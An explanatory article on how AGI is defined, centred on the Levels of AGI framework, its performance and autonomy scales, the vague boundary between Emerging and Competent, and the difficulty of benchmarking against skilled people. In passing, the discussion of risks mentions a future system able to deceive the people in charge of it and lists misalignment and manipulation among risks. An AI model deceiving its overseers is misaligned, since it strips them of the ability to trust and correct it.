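# Definitions of AGI and the stages from emerging to advanced AGI

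## What AGI means and what a definition has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, can do little beyond a specific task, such as playing chess, recognising faces or diagnosing one family of diseases. AI companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some governments refer to it in their AI policies.

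Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that AGI has no agreed definition, and current uses of the term differ widely. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), applies the label “Emerging AGI” to a general system that performs about as well as an unskilled person. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence, an intellect far above human level in every useful domain. Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on every test result a system has produced and still disagree about whether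 it is AGI.

### Where the term came from

Before the term "AGI" existed, human-level intelligence was already a goal of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

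The earliest known use of the term “artificial general intelligence” is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production could destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. Gubrud described AI systems that would “rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed”, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be able to replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. He wrote that these systems need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

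Gubrud's paper had little influence on the term's later use. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled “Real AI”. He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested “artificial general intelligence”. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel learned of it only some years later. The exact date of the coinage is a little uncertain. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, put it in 2001. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists his chapter as forthcoming in “Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence”, so the phrase was at least in the book's subtitle by then.

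In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) loosely defined AGI as AI systems with “a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control” that could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems new to them. The editors rejected the rival name “human-level intelligence”. They argued that people are good at some tasks and poor at others, so a single human level is very hard to define, especially for a machine that works quite differently. Later attempts to define AGI have faced the same difficulty.

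AI researchers who were active at the time remember the new term differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it reflected frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks. The famous example was Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson heard the term as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else, although some of the "narrow" work on games later helped to advance machine intelligence.

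AI companies then adopted the term and defined it in their own ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, AI systems “generally smarter than humans”. Fletcher and Khan compare the charter with Google's wording, under which AGI is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and with Microsoft's description of a common view, under which AI matches human performance at all tasks. These three wordings set different thresholds for AGI. Fletcher and Khan regard such definitions as political instruments, because a company's wording directs attention towards the capabilities that suit its business. Wordings also change with circumstances. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company's new principles focus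 less on a future AGI and more on the present than the charter did.

### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines AGI takes a position, explicitly or by default, on seven questions: which tasks count, whether they include physical tasks, which people the system is compared with, how well it must perform, whether it must learn new skills, whether it must be deployed or only capable of the tasks, and which tools it may use.

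The choice of tasks comes first because "most tasks" has no clear meaning without a list of tasks. Researchers turn such a list into a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark for legal reading could be a hundred contracts, each with one hidden error to find. The choice of tasks can decide the result, since a language model would do better on examination questions than on household chores. Morris and colleagues want tasks that resemble real ones and that people value, even where these are harder to score automatically, but they leave the list itself to future work.

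Some psychologists doubt that any list could define general intelligence. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, plan badly. The people who launched the term partly agree. Goertzel writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and Goertzel and Pennachin observe that most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. A definition can still work if "general" means broad compared with people, rather than able to solve every possible problem. It then depends even more on which human activities its author had in mind.

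Early descriptions of AGI included physical tasks, such as greasing a car in Minsky's and running a mine in Gubrud's. The coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, also centres on one, requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Later definitions mostly leave physical tasks out. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that the common definitions narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, because robots kept struggling to handle objects while computers mastered much that people find difficult. Morris and colleagues defend the narrower scope, arguing that physical skill adds to a system's generality but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world, in which case embodiment would be a means to AGI rather than a criterion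 for it.

A definition has to specify “human” as carefully as “task”. Fletcher and Khan point out that “human” in the company definitions could mean the best human at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. To quantify the comparison, researchers choose a reference group and collect a *human baseline*, which is that group's results on the same test. If 500 nurses take the same dosage quiz as an AI system, their scores are the baseline. Researchers can then report the system's *percentile*, the share of the group that it outperforms. A system at the 90th percentile of those nurses did better than 450 of them.

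A percentile means very little unless the comparison group is specified. If 20 in 100 adults can read sheet music, a system that reads it better than half of those 20 is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Among all 100 adults, the same system is at the 90th percentile, because it outperforms 10 of those who can read music and the 80 who cannot. For every level above their lowest AI level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

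The required level of performance raises a further problem because AI systems tend to have a *jagged profile*, meaning that their abilities are very uneven. For example, a system might prove difficult theorems but miscount the chairs in a photograph. A system that scored at the 95th percentile on eight of ten abilities and at the 10th on the other two would have an average percentile of 78. Because it beats the median person on most abilities, the same system would pass a “most tasks” definition set at the median but fail an “all tasks” definition by a wide margin.

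The definitions differ more over learning. A system might do a thousand jobs because it was trained on each of them, yet be unable to do a new one. Goertzel and Pennachin made learning part of their definition for this reason. Morris and colleagues also include learning, under metacognitive tasks, which range from learning new skills to knowing when to ask a person for help. François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further and defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

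A definition may also require that the system be deployed, though Morris and colleagues argue against this. A system could be able to do a doctor's work while the law forbids hospitals to use it, and a definition that required deployment would then exclude the system for legal reasons, whatever its abilities. There is some case for requiring deployment, since real work includes interruptions, unclear instructions and difficult colleagues that a test leaves out. Morris and colleagues try to address this by asking for realistic tasks.

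Short definitions most often omit whether the system being judged may use tools. An AI model in use runs inside a *harness*, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. A model that fails a long calculation on its own may get it right if its harness includes a calculator. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose the boundary between the model and the rest of the system. They acknowledge that it is awkward to count a system as more intelligent because it has been given tools, and compare this to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a computer. To keep the comparison with people fair, they want the people in the human baseline to have the same instructions and the same access to external tools.

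### Four definitions side by side

Morris and colleagues review nine definitions of AGI and related concepts, and four of them show how much a one-sentence definition can leave unspecified. Legg and Goertzel described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, described an unspecialised AI that “can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human”. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, asked for a flexible, general intelligence with “resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence”. The fourth definition comes from OpenAI's charter.

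| Choice | Legg and Goertzel | Shanahan | Marcus | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cognitive tasks typical of people | As broad a range as a human's | Flexible and general, with five sample tests | Most economically valuable work |
| Physical tasks | Not required | Unstated | Required by one sample test | Unstated |
| Reference group | “People” | “A human” | “Human intelligence” | “Humans” |
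| Threshold | Able to do the tasks | Breadth only | Comparable or better | Outperform |
| Learning new skills | Unstated | Required | Implied by “flexible” | Unstated |
| Ability or deployment | Ability | Ability | Ability | Arguably deployment |
| Tools allowed | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

A system might draft contracts, write software and interpret medical scans better than the typical professional, yet have no body and forget within a week whatever a user teaches it. It would satisfy the charter if jobs of this kind make up most paid work, a condition that has its own problems. Whether it meets Shanahan's definition depends on what counts as learning. Some researchers say language models learn when they pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, while others would require the skill to last. Legg and Goertzel's wording raises the same question, because learning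 on the job is one of the things people typically do.

Marcus's definition is the easiest of the four to apply because he attached tests to it. He proposed that an AGI should understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. The imagined system fails the cooking test, even though the definition does not mention a body. Morris and colleagues welcome the pairing of a definition with a benchmark but doubt that five tasks are enough. Failing some of them may show that a system is not AGI, but the five tasks leave most human abilities untested.

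### Criteria that researchers set aside

Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, now called the Turing test, is the best-known proposal for recognising a thinking machine. A person exchanges text with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a computer. Goertzel and Pennachin considered passing the test sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a machine without a body could be highly intelligent and still talk unconvincingly about ageing or having the flu. Morris and colleagues argue that passing isn't sufficient either, because language models already pass some versions of the test and in practice it shows how easily people are fooled. They still keep Turing's idea of replacing the question of whether a machine thinks with the question of what it can do.

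Consciousness was dropped for a more practical reason. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and literally understands. Scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, so no one could establish whether a machine met a definition that required it. Likeness to the brain was dropped because of a counterexample. The transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, performs well without learning as people do, and Morris and colleagues infer that general ability does not require resemblance to the brain. They classify Gubrud's definition as partly brain-based because of its clause on complexity and speed. The clause supports that classification, but Gubrud says in the next sentences that neither brain-modelling nor consciousness is required.

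The resulting rule, that intelligence concerns "what, not how", appears in almost the same form in Goertzel and Pennachin and in Burnell and colleagues. It makes AGI measurable, but a definition that ignores mechanism depends entirely on tests to show that a system qualifies. Exams for people rely on the fact that human abilities tend to come together, so someone who passes the bar exam can usually do much else that lawyers do. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may lack those other abilities, and that such exams cannot separate flexible skill from the reproduction of training data. The tests therefore need *construct validity*, which is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test in difficult English has poor construct validity because it also measures reading.

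A definition based on behaviour alone also ignores the computing resources a system uses. Goertzel and Pennachin discuss AIXI, a mathematical design by Marcus Hutter that can pursue any goal at least as well as any real program, provided it has infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. Judged by behaviour, AIXI is among the most intelligent programs in the book they edited. Another contributor, Pei Wang, defines intelligence as adapting to the world with insufficient knowledge and resources, so by his definition AIXI has none. The editors suggested a separate notion of "efficient intelligence" that takes resources into account. In their example, a program that scores 500 on an imaginary computer IQ test using 5,000 machines has more intelligence, but less efficient intelligence, than one that scores 100 using a single machine. Most later definitions of AGI set no limit on the resources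 a system can use.

A capability definition also deliberately leaves open whether a system understands or experiences anything, which Morris and colleagues consider a worthwhile question for separate research. It leaves out what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Burnell and colleagues list willingness to take risks and alignment with human values among the tendencies that need their own tests. The exclusion of mechanism may be temporary, because Morris and colleagues expect that research into the inner workings of neural networks could one day provide measures of process that a definition might use.

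### “Emerging” and “advanced”

Morris and colleagues define “Emerging AGI” as a system whose performance is “equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human” over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is the first level in their ranking of general AI systems, and its requirements are low enough that they placed the ChatGPT of 2023 there.

"Advanced AGI" has no agreed definition. Morris and colleagues do not use that name for any of their levels, so their framework does not define "emerging AGI" and "advanced AGI" as a pair. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but he did not use "advanced" to mark a stage. He described the same prospect with and without the adjective, and Morris and colleagues omit it when they cite his definition. As a loose label for whatever is above a scheme's first stage, "advanced AGI" can mean anything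 from the ability of a median professional to superintelligence. A claim that uses the term can be checked only if it specifies the scheme and the threshold.

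## How the Levels of AGI framework separates emerging from higher levels

The Levels of AGI framework sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, Emerging, and placed no general system at Level 2, Competent. Whether a system counts as AGI here usually depends on the boundary between Emerging and Competent, which is also the boundary the framework defines least precisely.

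The framework passed peer review in 2024 as a position paper, a format in which researchers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) offer the levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

### The six principles

From their review of nine definitions, Morris and colleagues drew six principles that any definition of AGI should follow:

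1. Judge capabilities, not processes.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. Judge potential, not deployment.
5. Choose realistic tasks that people value.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The levels themselves come from the second and sixth principles, and the other four are rules for testing.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models such as GPT-4 and Claude were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle more than text and learn tasks from a few examples. In response, Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but also require performance. They argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough across its range of tasks.

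"Levels of AGI" takes its idea of a path from the car industry, where engineers and regulators use standard levels of driving automation. The paper calls for each level of AGI to have its own benchmarks, list of risks and description of how people would work with such a system. It provides the risks and the descriptions, but the benchmarks do not exist.

### Two dimensions and six levels

Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. "Levels of AGI" combines the two in a grid, with rows for performance levels and separate columns for narrow and general systems.

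| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on some tasks | None |
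| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (the authors call this cell artificial superintelligence, ASI) |

SHRDLU, one of the older examples, dates from around 1970 and followed typed instructions about toy blocks. Mechanical Turk, another older example, is an online marketplace where people do small tasks, which makes it general but not AI. "Levels of AGI" describes all its placements as approximate and says that firm ones would need a standard benchmark.

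Level 4 is called "Virtuoso" in the 2024 text, but the authors later renamed it "Exceptional" without changing the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the newer name. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It focuses on preparing for Exceptional AGI and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. The company therefore already makes some practical use of the levels, whatever their problems as a measuring instrument.

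AlphaFold shows why the grid needs separate dimensions for performance and generality. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and "Levels of AGI" places it at Level 5 because it does so better than the world's top scientists. It does nothing else, so it is no closer to AGI than a chess program is. At the top of the general column, the paper describes a superintelligence that would be able to do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

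A system can also score lower in use than in principle. "Levels of AGI" estimates that DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022, is an Expert system but may be only Competent in ordinary use, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best pictures. This complicates the principle that potential is enough, because a tester has to decide whose prompts reveal a system's potential. The paper also calls for benchmarks that come close to the performance users actually get.

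### The boundary between Emerging and Competent

Level 2 (Competent) requires higher performance than Level 1 (Emerging) and also changes who the system is compared with. An Emerging system only has to match unskilled people, while a Competent one has to match the median adult who has the relevant skill. For example, someone who knows no Portuguese can't translate a Portuguese contract, so a system that conveys the gist already does better than an unskilled person. To be Competent at the same task, it has to translate as well as the median adult who knows the language.

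Emerging (Level 1) is therefore a very wide band. A system that does better than 45% of skilled adults on every task is far more than "somewhat better" than an unskilled person, but it stays at Emerging because it has not reached the 50th percentile and the framework has no level in between. A system that barely matches a beginner gets the same rating, so years of progress within Level 1 could leave ratings unchanged.

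The boundary also depends on who counts as skilled. For written English, the framework's comparison group is literate, fluent adults, which includes most adults in an English-speaking country. For other tasks, the group is harder to define. Suppose 100 people in a town can program, and the best 20 do it for a living. A system that programs better than 75 of the 100 is well above the median of those who can program, but worse than all 20 professionals.

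Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, prefers the stricter comparison with skilled adults because employers hire specialists, so beating people picked at random isn't very interesting. *Levels of AGI* applies its own definition more loosely. It justifies DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that the model makes better images than most people can draw. But most people cannot draw well, so beating them doesn't show that the model reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, the standard for Expert.

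The third uncertainty is how many tasks count as "most". To be a Competent AGI, a system must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. More generally, a system earns a level if it scores at or above a percentile *T* on at least a share *q* of the tasks. Morris and colleagues set *T* at 50 for Competent, 90 for Expert and 99 for Exceptional, but they decline to fix *q*.

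A system's level can depend on the choice of *q*. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a system reaches the skilled median on 70 and beats only unskilled people on the other 30. If “most” means more than half, the system is a Competent AGI, with 19 tasks to spare. If “most” means 90%, the same results make it an Emerging AGI, 20 tasks short of Competent.

If the system then improves to the 99th percentile on each of the 70 tasks while the other 30 stay the same, its rating under the majority rule rises from Competent to Exceptional AGI, because it now meets the Level 4 threshold on more than half the tasks. Under the 90% rule it is still Emerging. A higher *q* makes the rating depend more on a system's weaknesses and less on its strengths, so the choice of *q* can change the rating of a system with uneven abilities by three levels.

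*Levels of AGI* gives inconsistent hints about *q*, the share of a benchmark that a system must pass at a given level to be credited with that level. It first suggests that a majority is enough. In the next passage, it predicts that the share will be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything, and it calls the share an open research question. The second passage is the better guide because it addresses the question directly, and under it the invented system is Emerging.

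*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "Broad" column between Narrow and General for systems that are expert in some fields and passable in others. Its middle stage requires mastery of about 20% of typical tasks, and the next stage requires about 90%. The paper takes the 20% from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, but offers no evidence that 20% of human skills would cover most of what people need done.

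*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a much stricter rule. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and an agent reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family. The agent's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. A high score in one family can't make up for a low score in another, so the rule doesn't need to define "most". The drawback is that one badly designed test can keep a capable system from reaching a level.

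Some of the original authors have since moved towards a stricter definition. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a level of AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes of higher ability above it. A literal floor is the lowest point, which would put *q* at 100%. They probably mean something less exact, since the 2023 paper allows for human unevenness, but they do not give a share either.

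Requiring a system to meet a level's standard on every task would also cause a problem at the bottom of the scale. Todd wrote in 2026 that the leading systems were still worse than almost all humans at some ordinary activities, such as managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days. On those tasks they would not reach Level 1. The framework has no level for a general AI system that does worse than an unskilled person, because Level 0 covers only non-AI systems. So even the Emerging rating of 2023 makes sense only if a system can fall below Level 1 on some tasks.

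### Whether Emerging AGI is a kind of AGI

Readers of the framework disagree about whether “Emerging AGI” is a form of AGI, as the label suggests. METR counts Emerging as one of five levels of AGI. Todd puts DeepMind's threshold for AGI at the 50th percentile of skilled people, which excludes Emerging systems. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) says the framework places current systems at “Competent” narrow AI and not at “any level of genuine AGI”.

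"Levels of AGI" rates language models as Competent Narrow AI for a subset of tasks, such as short essays and simple code, and as Emerging AGI overall. Krakauer reports only the narrow rating. This is an easy mistake to make, because a reader who thinks of AGI as a threshold will look for a yes or no answer, which the paper's table doesn't give.

The wording of "Levels of AGI" mostly suggests that Emerging AGI is a precursor to AGI. The paper describes its subject as “AGI models and their precursors” and identifies Competent AGI as the best match for many earlier conceptions of AGI. Of the definitions it reviews, it places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, which requires only breadth, at Emerging. It places three others at Competent: Legg's, Shanahan's, and that of DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million. The paper matches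 OpenAI's charter to Level 4.

The same system can be AGI by one respected definition and three levels short of it by another. In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues wrote that many experts expected models to meet the thresholds for AGI soon. That expectation would make little sense if the Emerging rating of 2023 meant that models had already reached AGI.

A car that can hold its speed on a motorway is on the scale of driving automation, but it is not self-driving. An Emerging AGI is on the scale of AGI in the same sense. People who cite the 2023 rating as evidence that AGI has arrived are relying on the label, since "Levels of AGI" also says that the models needed better performance as well as breadth.

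### The separate scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade how capable a system is separately from how much autonomy people give it. The autonomy scale has six levels, which describe how a person and the system share the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None needed | Those that exist already |
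| 1: Tool | The person is in full control and automates small sub-tasks | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and agree on goals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to the AI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
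| 5: Agent | The AI works on its own | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

*Levels of AGI* says that progress in capability “unlocks” a level of autonomy. A system that misjudges its own limits would be a poor collaborator because it would not know when to ask for help. People can still choose a lower level of autonomy than a system can handle. The paper gives the example of a future car that can drive itself anywhere. A learner would still need to drive by hand, an examiner would want to watch a candidate do so, and an enthusiast might drive for fun. The driver might also have to take over if bad weather blinded the sensors.

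The risk from an AGI depends on both its capability level and its autonomy level. A hospital, for example, could own an Expert-level system but let it speak only when a doctor asks it a question, which is autonomy level 2. "Levels of AGI" associates Expert AGI with economic disruption and job losses. It places most of the extreme dangers at Exceptional AGI and above, where a system might be able to deceive the people in charge of it. It also says that some risks should shrink as capability rises, such as the risk that a system does a task wrongly.

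People are likely to use a narrow system as a consultant (autonomy level 2) only once it is rated Expert, but a general system need only be Emerging. *Levels of AGI* explains that general systems perform unevenly, so one rated Emerging may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can rely on it for those.

In 2023, *Levels of AGI* gave autonomous personal assistants as its example of autonomy level 5, marked them as not yet unlocked, and described them as likely only with Exceptional AGI. By early 2026, Todd writes, AI systems could complete coding tasks lasting several hours at an expert level, though he did not think they had reached even Competent AGI. Part of the reason is that their abilities were uneven, and coding was one of their strongest skills. Autonomy level 5 also requires a system to act as people intend without constant oversight and to know when to consult them,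 which an agent that works alone for hours does not necessarily do. Even so, people are handing over control earlier than the paper's table would suggest, so a low AGI level is weak evidence that a system is closely supervised.

### Whether anyone can apply the framework

The framework does not supply the list of tasks, the required share of tasks or the measurements of human performance needed to rate a system. Morris and colleagues ask which tasks make up generality, what proportion a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They leave these questions to later work because, they argue, a benchmark this important needs contributions from people in many organisations and disciplines.

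The lack of a fixed task list matters as much as the lack of a fixed share of tasks that a system must pass. In the invented example, the system fell short on 30 tasks out of 100. Suppose a second team splits each of those 30 tasks into three smaller ones, and the system is equally weak on all of them. The benchmark now has 160 tasks, and the system reaches the skilled median on 70 of them, or 44%. It loses its Competent rating even under the majority rule, though neither the system nor the abilities being tested have changed. Any count of tasks has this weakness unless the designers agree on what counts as a single task and how much weight each one gets.

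"Levels of AGI" argues that no list of tasks could be complete, because a general system can do more things than anyone can write down. It therefore calls for a living benchmark, with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. Testers would keep looking for failures. To show that a system is not at a given level, they would only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the system kept passing, even on new tasks, any undiscovered failures would eventually be too unusual to matter in practice.

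This is a sensible way to run a test, and it lets the framework rule out levels before anyone has finished the benchmark. Todd's article comes close to doing the same. His evidence against AGI includes simple web navigation, running a vending machine when customers try to scam it, and retaining lessons for more than about a week. He doesn't measure these against skilled adults. The list also describes the systems of early 2026, so it needs regular updates.

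But the reply is hard to reconcile with the word "most". If a system can fail 10% of tasks and still hold a level, a few failures don't rule out that level unless ordinary tasks count for more than obscure ones. "Levels of AGI" seems to assume they do when it dismisses failures that are specialised or atypical. Few people would call the hypothetical system Competent if it failed 30 everyday tasks, such as booking a train or reading a chart, but many would if the 30 tasks were rare. To be usable, the framework would have to specify how common or how important each task is.

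People who do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, so the tasks a person has passed help predict how they will do on tasks they have never tried. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to this correlation between abilities, not to the number of them. If AI abilities are also strongly correlated, a modest benchmark could stand in for an endless list of tasks. Otherwise, a system that passes the benchmark could still fail at any new task.

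Krakauer looked for such a correlation in the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. On four common benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models from March 2023 to March 2024. That share fell to 64% from September 2024 onward, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later figure rests on only four models, and he treats his results as provisional. The correlations are probably inflated, since newer models tend to be better at everything. If the decline is real, a model's results on one set of tasks have become a poorer guide to its results on others, and the framework's living benchmark would need to be larger to compensate.

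Even with a perfect list of what to test, testers would not have enough people to compare systems with. Every level from Competent to Exceptional requires results from adults who have the skill being tested, so each skill needs a different group. Burnell and colleagues, who include three of the framework's original authors, acknowledge that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people. They propose using a broad sample of educated adults, which is easier to recruit, but results from that sample alone cannot produce a rating on the 2023 scale.

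Testing whether a system has reached the higher levels requires large samples of people. Suppose a system beats every skilled adult in a random sample. To conclude with 95% confidence that it would beat at least 90% of all skilled adults, a tester needs 29 people, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just under 0.05. For the 99% that Exceptional requires, the tester needs 299. A benchmark of 100 tasks would then require almost 30,000 test sessions with people who have the right skills. No sample could prove that a system outperforms 100% of humans.

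The skilled adult is also not a fixed standard. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Someone judging a self-driving car would compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers it would replace. By the same logic, the fair comparison for a programming system may be a programmer who already uses AI. Each improvement in AI would then raise the human median, and a system that would easily have reached the Competent level a few years earlier could fall short of it.

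*Levels of AGI* suggests that developers document the level a model has reached on each task. Readers could then apply their own value of *q*. For the invented system, "skilled median on 70 tasks, above unskilled on 30" is more informative than either label it could receive.

### Ratings since 2023

"Levels of AGI" gave overall ratings only for AI as of September 2023. It rated leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The 2024 version kept both the date and the ratings. According to Todd, a 2025 update still rates AI as Emerging, not yet Competent. The repeated rating should not be taken as a fresh test of each year's models.

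DeepMind's 2026 papers don't include a new rating. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems. Morris, Altman and colleagues leave assessing particular models to future research, but they work through one small example with real scores that partly shows what a modern rating would involve.

One comparison of two Google models with people uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest, and the reference group is strong human competitors. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and the reference group is people in general. For each test, the model's *z-score* is its score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 0 is the human average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

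On the mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. That is about the 98th percentile under the paper's assumption that human scores follow a bell curve. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average, or around the 15th percentile. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, or roughly the 99th and 68th percentiles.

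The authors do not convert these results into levels, but on the framework's scale the older model would be Expert at the contest and below Competent at the puzzles. The newer one would be Expert at the contest, just short of Exceptional, and about Competent at the puzzles. The lower of the two ratings rose from Emerging at best to about Competent within one generation of models, which shows how quickly a rating from 2023 can go out of date. These results do not make Gemini 3 Pro a Competent AGI, because two tests are far from "most" cognitive tasks and the comparison is with people in general, not the skilled adults the framework calls for.

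Too many people do well on the puzzles for a model to show that it is better than 99% of people. By the same figures, a perfect score would be only 1.57 standard deviations above the human average, or about the 94th percentile on the same bell-curve assumption. A benchmark for the upper levels would need tasks hard enough to separate the best people from those who are only good. To separate Emerging from Competent, a benchmark would need ordinary tasks that AI systems still fail.

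## Other ways of dividing AGI into stages

In Levels of AGI, a system moves up mainly by outperforming a larger share of skilled people. In other schemes, it moves up when it covers a wider range of work, needs less supervision or begins to improve itself. They also start at very different points, so a system can be well past the first stage of one scheme without having reached the first stage of another.

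### Stages based on the range of human ability

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term AGI, divides it into three stages in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. A "minimal AGI" can do every cognitive task an ordinary person can be expected to do, and perhaps more. A "full AGI" can achieve everything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far beyond that. Legg says he has tried several times to define ASI but has found a significant problem with every attempt.

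Legg based the minimum for AGI on what people can typically do. A lower minimum would include systems that fail at things we expect people to be able to do, and a much higher one would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent. He separates full AGI from minimal AGI because building a machine that matches typical human thinking doesn't prove that its makers know how to produce exceptional thinking.

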